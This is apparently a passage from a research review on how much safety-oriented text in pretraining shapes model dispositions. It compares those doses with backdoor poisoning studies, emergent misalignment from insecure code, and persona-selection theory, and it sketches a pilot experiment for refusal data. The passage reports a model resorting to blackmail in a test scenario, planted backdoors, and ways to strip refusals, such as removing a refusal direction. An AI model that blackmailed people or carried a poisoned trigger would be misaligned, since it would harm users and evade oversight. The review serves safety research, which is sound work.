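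The measures also differed, because Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for long tasks with tools, and they never ran chat or agentic tests of this kind. Their documents might not have improved such behavior even before post-training. In that case, OpenAI's result would be a failure to generalize, which longer-lasting training effects wouldn't fix. Running the chat tests after a little SFT, before any reinforcement learning, would help to separate the two problems. If a difference was present then and later disappeared, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause. If there was no difference to begin with, the documents were probably too narrow.

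The type of document and how closely it resembles the tests seem the most likely explanations, since they also fit Tice and colleagues' poor results with fiction. A developer who wants to try more text should therefore make it more varied before adding more of the same.

### Do models revert to what pretraining taught?

One argument for putting such text into pretraining is that models tend to drift back toward what they learned there. Ji, Wang and colleagues call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They observed that further fine-tuning weakens a model's alignment quickly at first, then more slowly once the model is close to its pretrained behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), they also found that training a model back to its unaligned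 state consistently had a lower loss than aligning it.

Their explanation treats a model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a dataset well can store it in fewer bits, so the compression rate measures how well the model fits that dataset. Suppose a model has trained on a large dataset D₁, such as pretraining text, and a small one D₂, such as alignment data. Adding a little unrelated text makes the fit to both worse, but at different speeds:

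loss of fit to D₂ ≈ k × loss of fit to D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

For the pretraining and post-training data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, k is about 130. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The smaller dataset is the less stiff spring, so the same force stretches it further.

The theory treats all the training text as a single pool and ignores the order of training, so it implies that moving a fixed amount of safety text from post-training to pretraining would not protect that text's effect. If documents about AI make up 1 percent of the pool, they would still lose their effect faster than the other 99 percent. Adding more of them should help, and ten times as much text should lose its effect about a tenth as fast.

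Tice and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the theory. The base models were told in the prompt that they were AIs, so the fairest comparison is with the post-trained models that had a similar system prompt. From base to post-trained model, misaligned choices rose by 12 to 15 points in the four models with 500 million tokens of documents about good choices, including those trained on filtered web text. They rose by 3 and 6 points in the two models with 5.5 billion tokens. More text went with less reversion, as the theory predicts. But with 11 times as much text, a proportional drop would have left an increase of only a little over 1 point. The models with more text also started receiving it earlier, which could have had its own effect.

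The theory makes the simplifying assumptions that the datasets are independent and that the added text is tiny compared with the alignment data. It also describes how well a model compresses text, which may not reflect how it behaves. Changing a few words can turn a refusal into compliance with little effect on the compression rate. The formula is therefore more useful as evidence that the amount of data matters than as a guide to how much a developer needs.

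Kutasov and colleagues mean something different when they write that a model reverts to its "pretraining prior". They suspect that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail because its safety training consisted mostly of chats and didn't cover tool use. Without that training, the model may have continued the scenario as it would a science fiction story. In support of this, they found that a Claude model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

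If this version is right, the documents would have to outweigh only the other text about how AIs behave, which is a small part of the corpus, and they would matter most in situations that post-training didn't cover. One percent of the corpus would then be a large dose, because Tice and colleagues' filter flagged only 9.3 percent of pretraining data as possibly about AI, and their documents may have made up a tenth or more of the text on that subject.

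### Varying the dose from 1 million to 1 billion tokens

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of dose without a trigger in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading routes. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. The team trained base models on one set or the other, then on 100 million tokens of ordinary instruction data and 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. They then tested the models on cases where the two led to different choices.

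The table shows how often models chose the crew that the charter required. The control models trained on unrelated text instead of the documents. In the last column, 2 percent of the task examples favored the cheapest crew over the charter.

| Model | Tokens of charter documents | Charter choice | Control | Charter choice with 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 1 million | 18% | 21% | 7% |
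| | 5 million | 39% | 29% | 7% |
| | 19 million | 49% | 18% | 9% |
| | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 5 million | 48% | 40% | 5% |
| | 19 million | 46% | 32% | 6% |
| | 50 million | 62% | 26% | 8% |
| | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion parameters | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| | 1 billion | 89% | Not tested | 17% |

These counts include repetition. The largest dose, for example, came from about 250 million tokens of distinct text.

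Adding 1 million tokens of the documents had no effect on the 12-billion-parameter model, while 19 million had a clear effect. The result at 5 million is uncertain, because the control models differed from each other by as much as 11 points and the team trained most models only once. In the largest model, going from 190 million tokens to 1 billion made no difference, so the effect had probably leveled off. The documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model, even at 50 million tokens.

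In the last column, only 164 of the 8,192 examples conflicted with the charter, but they nearly eliminated its influence at every dose. Raising the dose from 190 million tokens to 1 billion increased the share of charter choices only from 13 to 17 percent, so adding more documents evidently did little to protect against later examples that contradicted them. Yet in conversation, the largest model still explained and endorsed the charter about as well as before. This fits OpenAI's result, in which a difference remained on questions about AI behavior after it had disappeared from most other tests.

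Part of the documents' effect came from worked examples that applied the rules to specific cases. When the team replaced these with general descriptions, the 12-billion-parameter model chose the charter's crew 37 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the original mix. Replacing SFT on the task with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a separate 26-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first, the advantage over the control shrank to 8 points.

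The setting is artificial, and the charter applies to one narrow task that the models had to learn from later examples. The team also notes that AI companies may have better methods. The amounts of text the team used are therefore not a guide to how much would make a model honest or harmless in general.

Baines and colleagues also tried to reproduce model spec midtraining, which Li, Wichers and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2026. (This is a different team from the one that added safety verdicts to web text.) The method trains a model on documents about its specification, the written account of how it should behave, before fine-tuning it on examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues had reported that this makes a model robust to later examples that contradict the specification.

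The reproduction varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contradicted the specification and kept the amount of midtraining text fixed. With no such examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model misbehaved in 6 percent of agentic tests after midtraining and fine-tuning, compared with 44 percent after fine-tuning alone. When 2 percent of the examples were contradictory, the rates were 31 percent with midtraining and 65 percent without it. At 20 percent, the midtrained model returned to the original model's rate of 67 percent. A newer Qwen3 model returned to its original rate only when 80 percent of the examples were contradictory. The same documents can therefore have a large lasting effect or almost none, depending on the model and on how consistent the later training data is.

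## Whether backdoor doses predict the data needed for broad dispositions

Safety researchers used between 14 million and 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, while Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens, to install the gibberish backdoor. A developer comparing these figures might suspect that the safety researchers used far too much text, reasoning that if 250 documents, or even 0.1 percent of a corpus, can teach a bad behavior, a similar amount of refusals should be able to teach a good one.

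The inference from backdoors to broad dispositions has some support, because training applies the same next-token loss to gibberish and refusals and so doesn't favor attackers over developers. But refusals have to work without a trigger, and an attacker who wanted a model to be cruel to everyone would face the same difficulty. Even with a trigger, Zhang and colleagues could not get coherent harmful compliance by poisoning 0.1 percent of the corpus, at least ten times the dose that produced the full gibberish effect.

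### Competing text

Safety data without a trigger competes with all the other text in the corpus about how people respond to dangerous requests or what an AI does when nobody is watching.

Token counts from Tice and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much text competes. They used a blocklist to find documents about AI, including negative mentions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3 percent of their 500-billion-token corpus, or 46.5 billion tokens. To the unfiltered corpus they added 5 billion tokens about AI systems making good choices:

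share of the whole corpus = 5 ÷ (500 + 5) ≈ 1 percent

share of the text about AI = 5 ÷ (46.5 + 5) ≈ 10 percent

The second figure, which the team doesn't report, is probably too low. A blocklist can flag a whole page for a passing mention, and much of what it catches, such as product news, has nothing to do with how an AI behaves in a dilemma. If only a tenth of the flagged text were relevant, the added documents would make up about half of the relevant text.

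By the same arithmetic, 420,000 tokens would be less than 0.001 percent of the text about AI in that corpus, but they would be all of the text about a new trigger. This is the main reason to doubt that 250 documents would be enough to instill a disposition.

However, one of the team's comparisons doesn't fit a simple rule based on the documents' share of the relevant text. The team also added the documents to the filtered corpus, where they must have made up most of the remaining text about AI. The results were comparable to those from the unfiltered corpus, where the documents made up about a tenth of such text. If other text about AI had weakened the documents' effect in proportion to its amount, removing it should have helped considerably.

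The other text has some influence, since filtering it out without adding anything also reduced misaligned choices in the base model. Perhaps a tenth of the relevant text was enough for nearly the full effect, so a larger share could add little. Competition would then matter mainly at smaller doses, which the team didn't test throughout pretraining.

### Requests unlike the examples

A disposition also has to apply to requests that the training data doesn't cover. For example, the model has to extend what it learned from lock-picking and stolen phones to forged prescriptions, but still answer a pharmacist who asks how to spot one.

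A broad disposition could take more examples to teach than a backdoor if training on one subject has little effect on others. As a simplified calculation, suppose 250 examples are enough to teach a model one response to one string. If a refusal on one subject has only 5 percent as much effect on a request about another subject as a refusal on that same subject would, a developer would need 5,000 examples for the same effect. The 5 percent is made up, and the real figure would depend on the model and the subjects.

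Tice and colleagues wrote an average of 2,815 documents about good choices for each scenario they covered, about eleven times the 250 that installed the gibberish backdoor. They never tried fewer per scenario, so many of these documents may have been unnecessary. But 250 documents divided among their 2,671 scenarios would have left more than nine in ten without any.

Refusals are also harder to learn than gibberish, because each one has to be coherent and fit the request.

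### Broad changes from narrow fine-tuning

A disposition might also need less data than a backdoor. Post-training usually teaches refusals too, so refusal data in pretraining might only have to make those later lessons easier to learn or harder to remove. That is a lower standard than producing refusals without post-training, and the argument doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to do that.

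Emergent misalignment is a more serious reason to expect large effects from little data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this happened in 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

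Here a few thousand examples on one subject changed a model's behavior on many others, without a trigger. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and training on each set made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

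The team then varied the amount of bad data by mixing correct and incorrect answers, always with 6,000 examples in total:

| Share of bad examples | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | No misaligned answers on the tests, but a clear change inside the model |
| 25% | 1,500 | Broad misalignment from health advice |
| 75% | 4,500 | Mild broad misalignment from insecure code |

To detect the change at 5 percent, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity rose after training on as few as 300 bad examples, well before any bad behavior appeared in the tests. A small dose can therefore change a model in a way that ordinary tests don't detect.

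In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 50 to 90 examples of switching to German were enough in a dataset of 100,000, whereas bad health advice required up to a quarter of the dataset. Competing text is a plausible reason for the difference, since the bad advice was mixed with good answers to the same kind of question. But the size of the dataset was fixed, so the number of bad examples rose with their share, and we can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered. Wang and colleagues also caution that their results are not a lower bound.

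Mixing in a different kind of good data, ordinary helpful and harmless conversations, had an even stronger effect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with these conversations. Even when the code made up 90 percent of the mix, at most 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions and 2.1 percent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. But when a system prompt resembled the coding data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers again, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose.

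In effect, the coding context had become a trigger. A tenth of the data was enough to keep the bad behavior out of ordinary conversations, even though the model learned that behavior from the other nine-tenths. Safety data in pretraining is always mixed with much more text of other kinds, so a developer who adds a small number of refusals should expect the model to learn them first for the formats and subjects in which they appear.

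Model size and the form of the data also affect how broadly models generalize from narrow training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that training on insecure code produced consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Other data can produce it in smaller models, and Wang and colleagues note that Turner and colleagues reached a rate of 40 percent with 14 billion parameters. Still, if larger models generalize more broadly from narrow data, pretraining experiments on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters could overstate how much safety data a very large model needs.

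In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary web text can cause emergent misalignment. They searched a million documents from a pretraining corpus for text that activated the features behind it, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did.

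This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' backdoor experiment, in which written descriptions worked much better than dialogues. But those descriptions were about how an assistant behaves, while a story about a villain gives a model little reason to connect the villain with itself. For a broad disposition, the number of documents may matter less than whether they are recognizably about the assistant.

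### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an explanation for why training on insecure code should make a model hostile. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Someone who slips flaws into another person's code is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that person. But if the user asked for flawed code, writing it shows only a willingness to follow instructions.

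This theory bears directly on the dose. If the base model can already play a careful assistant, safety data doesn't have to teach it how, only to make that character more likely. An idealized calculation shows how few examples this might take. Let p be the initial probability of the wanted character, and suppose each example is L times as likely to come from that character as from the others. A model that updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule would, after n examples, have

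odds of the wanted character = p ÷ (1 − p) × L^n

With p = 0.001 and L = 2, 17 examples would raise the probability above 99 percent, regardless of the size of the corpus. Real training adjusts a model in small steps, so it would need far more than 17 examples. But selecting an existing character, like installing a backdoor, could still take a small number of examples that stays fairly constant as the corpus grows.

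The calculation also distinguishes the two arguments by how the number of examples needed grows. When planted and ordinary text compete directly, ten times as much competing text requires ten times as many refusals, whereas with selection, a wanted character that is ten times rarer at the start requires only three more examples.

Several results suggest that the characters exist before fine-tuning:

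- Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the model could hardly have learned a whole new character from it.
- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that four unrelated kinds of bad data affected the same small set of directions in a model's internal activity, which were present before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4 percent.
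- The internal activity that a question produces before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned the answer will be afterward, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found.

The second of these studies also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. Gu and colleagues found the opposite for facts, which models learned better when there were fewer of them and each appeared more often. The difference makes sense if a model learns the same character from bad medical advice and insecure code, whereas learning one person's birth date doesn't help it learn another's. If good behavior generalizes in the same way, a developer with a small budget for safety data should probably choose variety over repetition.

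The theory is less helpful for pretraining, because most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning models that were already pretrained. During pretraining, the model is still learning the characters, so safety data may have to help create the character that post-training will select.

The added data has to teach more for some traits than for others. Web text already includes many people who refuse to help with a crime, so post-training may need little help to select that behavior. Marks and colleagues note that other desirable traits, such as being comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory, rarely appear in fiction, and they recommend adding examples to the training data. A few hundred documents could easily be too few to establish a character that the corpus otherwise lacks.

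The rest of the corpus also influences which character the model starts from. A model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, and many AIs in fiction behave badly. Under this theory, competing text therefore still has an effect through p, but the effect should be weaker than in the direct competition. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how fully the theory explains AI assistants' behavior.

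### Unsafe images in training data

An experiment on image generators is the clearest test so far of whether a tendency without a trigger depends on the number of relevant training examples or their share of the data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters to produce images from written prompts. They varied how many of the training images were unsafe, a category that included nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. They tested each model on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe images.

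| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| Almost 9 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

A model trained on 96,000 unsafe images among 1 million produced unsafe output 26.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.6 percent when the same 96,000 were among 8 million. With the share fixed at 1.2 percent, an eightfold difference in the number of unsafe images did not significantly change the rate. The rate was higher when the dataset had only 100,000 images, which the team attributes to a lack of variety in such a small dataset.

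"The same number" here means the same number of distinct images. Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million images, so models trained on the smaller set processed each image about 26 times, and those trained on the larger set about three times. The smaller set could have had a stronger effect simply because the models processed its unsafe images more often.

To check this, the team trained another model for twice as long at a share of 0.6 percent. This doubled its exposure to unsafe images but raised the rate only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent. Doubling the share without longer training added 1.6 points. This is good evidence that the share determined the result, at least once training was long enough for the rate to level off.

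The team's explanation should also apply to language models, since image and language models both learn to match the frequencies in their training data. A suggestive prompt can produce a safe or an unsafe image, and having more safe images in the training data makes a safe one more likely.

The share of unsafe images still predicted some kinds of unsafe output poorly. Weapons made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe images in the 1.2 percent mix but added only 0.8 points to unsafe output, while nudity made up 27.9 percent and added 1.8 points. The dose had no clear relationship with the amount of hateful or self-harm imagery, which depends more on context. Similarly, a given share of refusals might work well for requests with obvious warning signs but poorly for requests where the harm depends on who is asking.

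When trained with no unsafe images, the model produced unsafe output 16.6 percent of the time. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe lowered this only to 13.6 percent. The team thinks the model combined things it had learned from harmless images. A broad behavior can thus occur at a rate far above zero without any dose, which makes the effect of a small dose hard to detect.

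Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on entirely safe, attractive pictures, and every model became less safe. The gap between the models trained with 0 and 9.6 percent unsafe images shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points, so about 70 percent of it remained. They did not try reinforcement learning, and all their models had the same basic design.

The experiment is a better guide to base models than to assistants, because an image generator has no Assistant character for a few examples to select. In a language model, a small number of refusals might still have a large effect by selecting that character. But no comparable experiment has kept the number of refusals fixed while increasing the amount of other text.

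### Toxic text and easier control

When post-training also addresses a disposition, more pretraining data on it can have opposite effects before and after post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, to about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They kept the filtered text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points, training two 1-billion-parameter models on each mix.

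They had the models continue two sets of prompts, and an automatic rating service scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 100. Base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts rose to 20 percent. At 10 percent, for example, the score on the Toxigen prompts was 49.5, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on filtered text alone. After post-training, the order was different:

| Share of 4chan posts | Toxigen after SFT | Toxigen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO |
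|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

The models trained on 10 or 15 percent toxic text ended up the least toxic, and toxicity rose again at 20 percent. The effect was small after SFT, less than 2 points on Toxigen, but large after DPO. The mix whose base model looked best responded worst to DPO.

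Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents concepts. A model has to represent many more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, they measure its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

In a toy model with 4 dimensions and 12 concepts, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and they became less entangled as the model trained on more examples of them. A model that has trained on plenty of toxic text may therefore represent toxicity more distinctly, which would let later training suppress it without disturbing other abilities.

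In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on 4chan than from that of a model trained without it. The team also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Weak steering lowered the Toxigen score to 16.25 for the model trained with 10 percent toxic text and to 36.30 for the model trained with none, and it worsened their predictions of ordinary text by almost the same amount.

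Resistance to jailbreaks is less certain. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5 percent of harmful requests against the model trained with toxic text and 46 percent against the one trained without it. The test had only 200 requests, so the difference could be due to chance.

The same process may explain why the model that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about bad choices ended up better than the untreated one. The amount of data needed to instill a disposition therefore depends on how post-training affects it, and adding more of the data that most improves the base model won't necessarily improve the finished assistant.

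The experiment concerned rude or hateful continuations, and its smallest dose of toxic text was already about a billion tokens. The results don't mean that developers should add toxic text, or that too many refusals would make an assistant less safe. The team says developers would have to find the best share of toxic text by experiment.

### What carries over from backdoors

Backdoor research shows that text can have a lasting effect on a model even when it makes up a minute part of the pretraining corpus, so a small total share is no reason to dismiss a dataset. But the effect can be much too weak to matter for a disposition. In the image experiment, raising the share of unsafe images in the training data from zero to 1.2 percent increased unsafe output by about 3.3 percentage points for each percentage point of unsafe images. If the effect stayed proportional at lower shares, a share of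 0.001 percent would add 0.003 points, and detecting that would take about two billion test images per model.

Late data has more influence on broad dispositions, as it does on backdoors. Backdoor researchers found that the effect of planted examples fades during further clean training, and Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents by adding a much smaller amount near the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning comes later still, and it quickly changes a model's behavior for better or worse. After 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps.

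If a hundred or so examples can reverse a broad change, a good disposition created by adding safety data to pretraining could be just as easy to reverse, unless later training supports it. Safety training gave little protection in the same study. When the team fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the standard version did after the same fine-tuning.

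The figure of 250 documents applies to one trigger and one very simple response in a base model, so it doesn't predict how many documents a broad disposition needs. It isn't a reliable lower bound either, since getting a model to select a character it already knows, near the end of training, might take fewer examples than teaching it a new string. But 250 documents containing refusals, spread through a whole pretraining run, would very probably be too few.

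The safety studies also don't show how many more documents a disposition needs than a backdoor does. The gibberish backdoor took 420,000 tokens to install. Tice and colleagues' smaller doses were about 1,200 times that amount, Minder and colleagues' reflections were about 6,400 times, and the largest dose of documents about good choices was about 13,000 times. The backdoor figure is a measured threshold, but the researchers in the safety studies chose amounts they expected to work and didn't look for the minimum, so their doses may be far larger than necessary.

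Experiments with text added after pretraining suggest that the gap between backdoors and dispositions could be much smaller, at least for late data. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehavior with 14 million tokens of fiction, about 33 times the backdoor dose. Baines and colleagues found no effect from 1 million tokens of charter documents (about 2 times the dose) and a clear effect from 19 million (about 45 times), though they tested only one narrow task. The claim that dispositions need a thousand times as much data as backdoors is therefore as poorly supported as the claim that 250 documents are enough.

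## Finding and setting the amount for a training run

No published experiment has found the smallest amount of refusal data that works in pretraining, so a team planning a large run has to measure it. Suppose a team is about to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and wants the finished assistant to refuse requests to secretly track another person.

### Writing the test first

The team should build its test before it generates any training text, because a test written afterward tends to repeat the situations in that text. If the refusal dialogues are about phone-tracking apps and hidden GPS devices, the test should include situations that don't appear in them, such as working out a stranger's daily routine from public gym check-ins. Some of these situations should arise partway through a longer task in which the model uses tools.

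The team also has to check that the test can detect a model known to be bad, because a test that can't is unlikely to rank doses correctly. Tice and colleagues checked theirs by fine-tuning models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. The fine-tuned models chose the misaligned option much more often than before.

Choosing the main comparison at this point also helps. Four doses, six tests and two stages of post-training make 48 comparisons with the untreated model, and at the usual 5 percent level two or three of them would look significant by chance. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), an experiment on the effect of a single 194-token passage in pretraining, avoids this problem by registering one main comparison and treating other measures as secondary or exploratory.

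### Counting the relevant text already in the corpus

Refusals compete mainly with other text about the same kind of request, so the team needs an estimate of how much of it there is. Keyword search is a cheap start, but it both misses relevant text and flags irrelevant text. The estimate should correct for both:

relevant share = f × p + (1 − f) × m

Here f is the share of the corpus that the search flags, p is the share of flagged text that is relevant, and m is the share of unflagged text that is relevant. The team estimates p and m by labeling random samples. If the search flags 2 percent of the corpus, and 10 percent of the flagged text and 0.05 percent of the rest are relevant, then relevant text makes up about 0.25 percent of the corpus, or 25 billion tokens out of 10 trillion, and the search missed a fifth of that text. Because m is so small, the sample of unflagged text has to be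 large, and a language model will have to do most of the labeling.

Tice and colleagues' search for text about AI shows why both samples matter. They tuned their keyword list on 529 hand-labeled documents until it caught all 230 that portrayed AI or similar entities in conflict with humans. But most of the labeled documents came from AI safety websites or already contained science fiction terms, so perfect recall on them doesn't show how much the list missed in ordinary web pages. The list also flagged a lot of marginally relevant text, including a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course.

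The corpus has 25 billion tokens on the subject, so adding 500 million tokens of refusals would make refusals 2 percent of the total, and adding 10 billion would make them 29 percent.

### Four candidate amounts in 10 trillion tokens

The amounts that come up most often in this research look very different in a run of this size:

| Amount | Equivalent in 10 trillion tokens | Nearest evidence | How that experiment differed |
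|---|---|---|---|
| 420,000 tokens | 0.0000042% | Gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues | Had a trigger, no realistic post-training, at most 260 billion tokens of text |
| 500 million tokens | 0.005% | Late documents about good AI choices, Tice and colleagues | Made up 0.09% of base-model training |
| 0.1% | 10 billion tokens | Prompt copying and preferences, Zhang and colleagues | Came to only 100 million tokens |
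| 1% | 100 billion tokens | Documents about good AI choices throughout training, Tice and colleagues | Came to only 5.5 billion tokens |

The first amount, 0.1 percent, has the best evidence, but mostly for behavior that needs a trigger rather than the kind at issue here. One experiment near that amount tested an ability that needs no trigger. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09 percent of a 210-billion-token run, about 180 million tokens, with synthetic school mathematics problems. The model became significantly better at such problems, and slightly better at problems with more steps than any it had trained on.

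The last three amounts span a factor of 200. None of these experiments came near 10 trillion tokens, so they can't show where in that range the team should be. Placing the text late narrows the range. If the run ends with 100 billion tokens of midtraining, 1 billion tokens of refusals would be 1 percent of that phase, the same concentration as in the model that Tice and colleagues treated only in midtraining. One billion tokens is a reasonable upper limit for a pilot, which can then test whether a tenth or a hundredth of that amount works as well.

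### A pilot from a late checkpoint

Training a new model for every dose of dialogue data would be very expensive. Tice and colleagues estimate that a full run of their 6.9-billion-parameter model, including post-training, takes about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. That is about 36 GPU hours per billion tokens, so continuing from a saved model for 10 billion tokens would take about 360 GPU hours.

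The team needs more than the saved parameters to resume pretraining faithfully. Souly and colleagues could do this with Pythia because its developers had released the code, the intermediate models and the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how to adjust each parameter. In the resumed runs, the number of poisoned examples predicted whether the attack succeeded, as it had in the models they trained from scratch. This is some evidence that resumed runs are a fair substitute for training from scratch.

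The first round of the pilot could use 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of refusals, each in 10 billion tokens of training. Tenfold steps cover a wide range with few runs. If 10 million tokens have no effect and 100 million do, one more run at about 30 million narrows the threshold to a factor of roughly three. The refusals should replace ordinary text, so that every model trains for equally long. They should also be spread evenly from start to finish, so that the runs don't differ in when the model sees refusals.

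A second round separates number from share. The team takes the two doses on either side of the threshold and repeats them in a run ten times longer:

| Refusals | In 10 billion tokens of training | In 100 billion tokens of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 million tokens | 1% | 0.1% |

If the models in each row behave alike, the number of tokens matters. If the two models at 0.1 percent behave alike and the rows differ, the share matters. A result in between is quite possible, and the team could still use it to estimate roughly how fast the requirement grows with the length of the run. The test doesn't separate the two explanations perfectly, because the model also has more time to forget between refusals in the longer run.

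Each dose also needs a control with the same amount of neutral synthetic text, from the same generator and in the same format, such as dialogues about train timetables. Clean synthetic prose could change a model whatever its subject. In Minder and colleagues' smaller models, plain summaries with no values in them slightly improved resistance to jailbreaks. A second control, with dialogues that discuss tracking people but contain no refusals, would show whether the subject alone has an effect. This is plausible because documents about good and bad AI behavior both seemed to help in OpenAI's experiment.

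The first round has nine models: four treated, four with neutral text and one with nothing added. The second has five, because it needs only two doses. Together they take about 21,000 GPU hours. Judging by Tice and colleagues' settings, SFT and DPO would add some 175 hours per model. The whole pilot would take about 24,000 hours, a little more than one full run of their model.

### Confirming the dose in a longer run

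The pilot can suggest an amount that is too small or too large. Text near the end of training has a stronger immediate effect, so an amount that works from a late checkpoint may be too small if the team later spreads it over all 10 trillion tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw the same effect in a test unrelated to safety. They added faint noise to some of the training text and could detect it more reliably in text that the model had processed later.

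A pilot can also miss a real benefit. In Minder and colleagues' work, the advantage on moral dilemmas was tiny in the small experiment and large in the bigger one. A pilot can miss drawbacks too. General ability dropped slightly in their models with reflections in midtraining, but only at the larger scale. So before settling on an amount, the team should train at least one model with the added data and one control without it for much longer, preferably from scratch.

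Another option is to adjust the dose during the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk did this with invented facts. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and raised or lowered their frequency in the upcoming training text. At the end, the probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25 percent of questions about the facts correctly. This would be harder for refusals, because the program could test only the base model, while the team cares about the assistant. It would also make the final dose useless as a measurement, because it would depend on how the model was already performing.

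### Post-training, then more fine-tuning

Every model in the pilot should go through the same post-training as the real assistant, including reinforcement learning. The team should test the models after each stage to see where differences between them appear or disappear.

Post-training alone may get every model to refuse nearly all harmful requests, so the team should also fine-tune the finished models on harmless data and test them again. Tice and colleagues did this with 1.9 million conversations, and their models made misaligned choices about as often as before. But the conversations included multiple-choice questions that the models had already trained on in midtraining, in much the same format as the test. Fine-tuning on data that has nothing in common with the test would be a stricter check.

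Minder and colleagues used two other stress tests that need almost no compute. They replaced the special token that opens the assistant's turn with an ordinary word, and separately removed the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. Each change destroyed the refusals of every model, including those with reflections in pretraining. The models' answers about values degraded less, and the models trained on reflections from the start still did better than the others. A team that tests only in the standard chat format would not find out how much its model's refusals depend on that format.

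Alongside safety, the team should measure over-refusal, using harmless requests such as how to find a tracker hidden in one's own car. It should also measure general ability, because a weaker model may score as safe by failing to give useful answers.

### What the text costs

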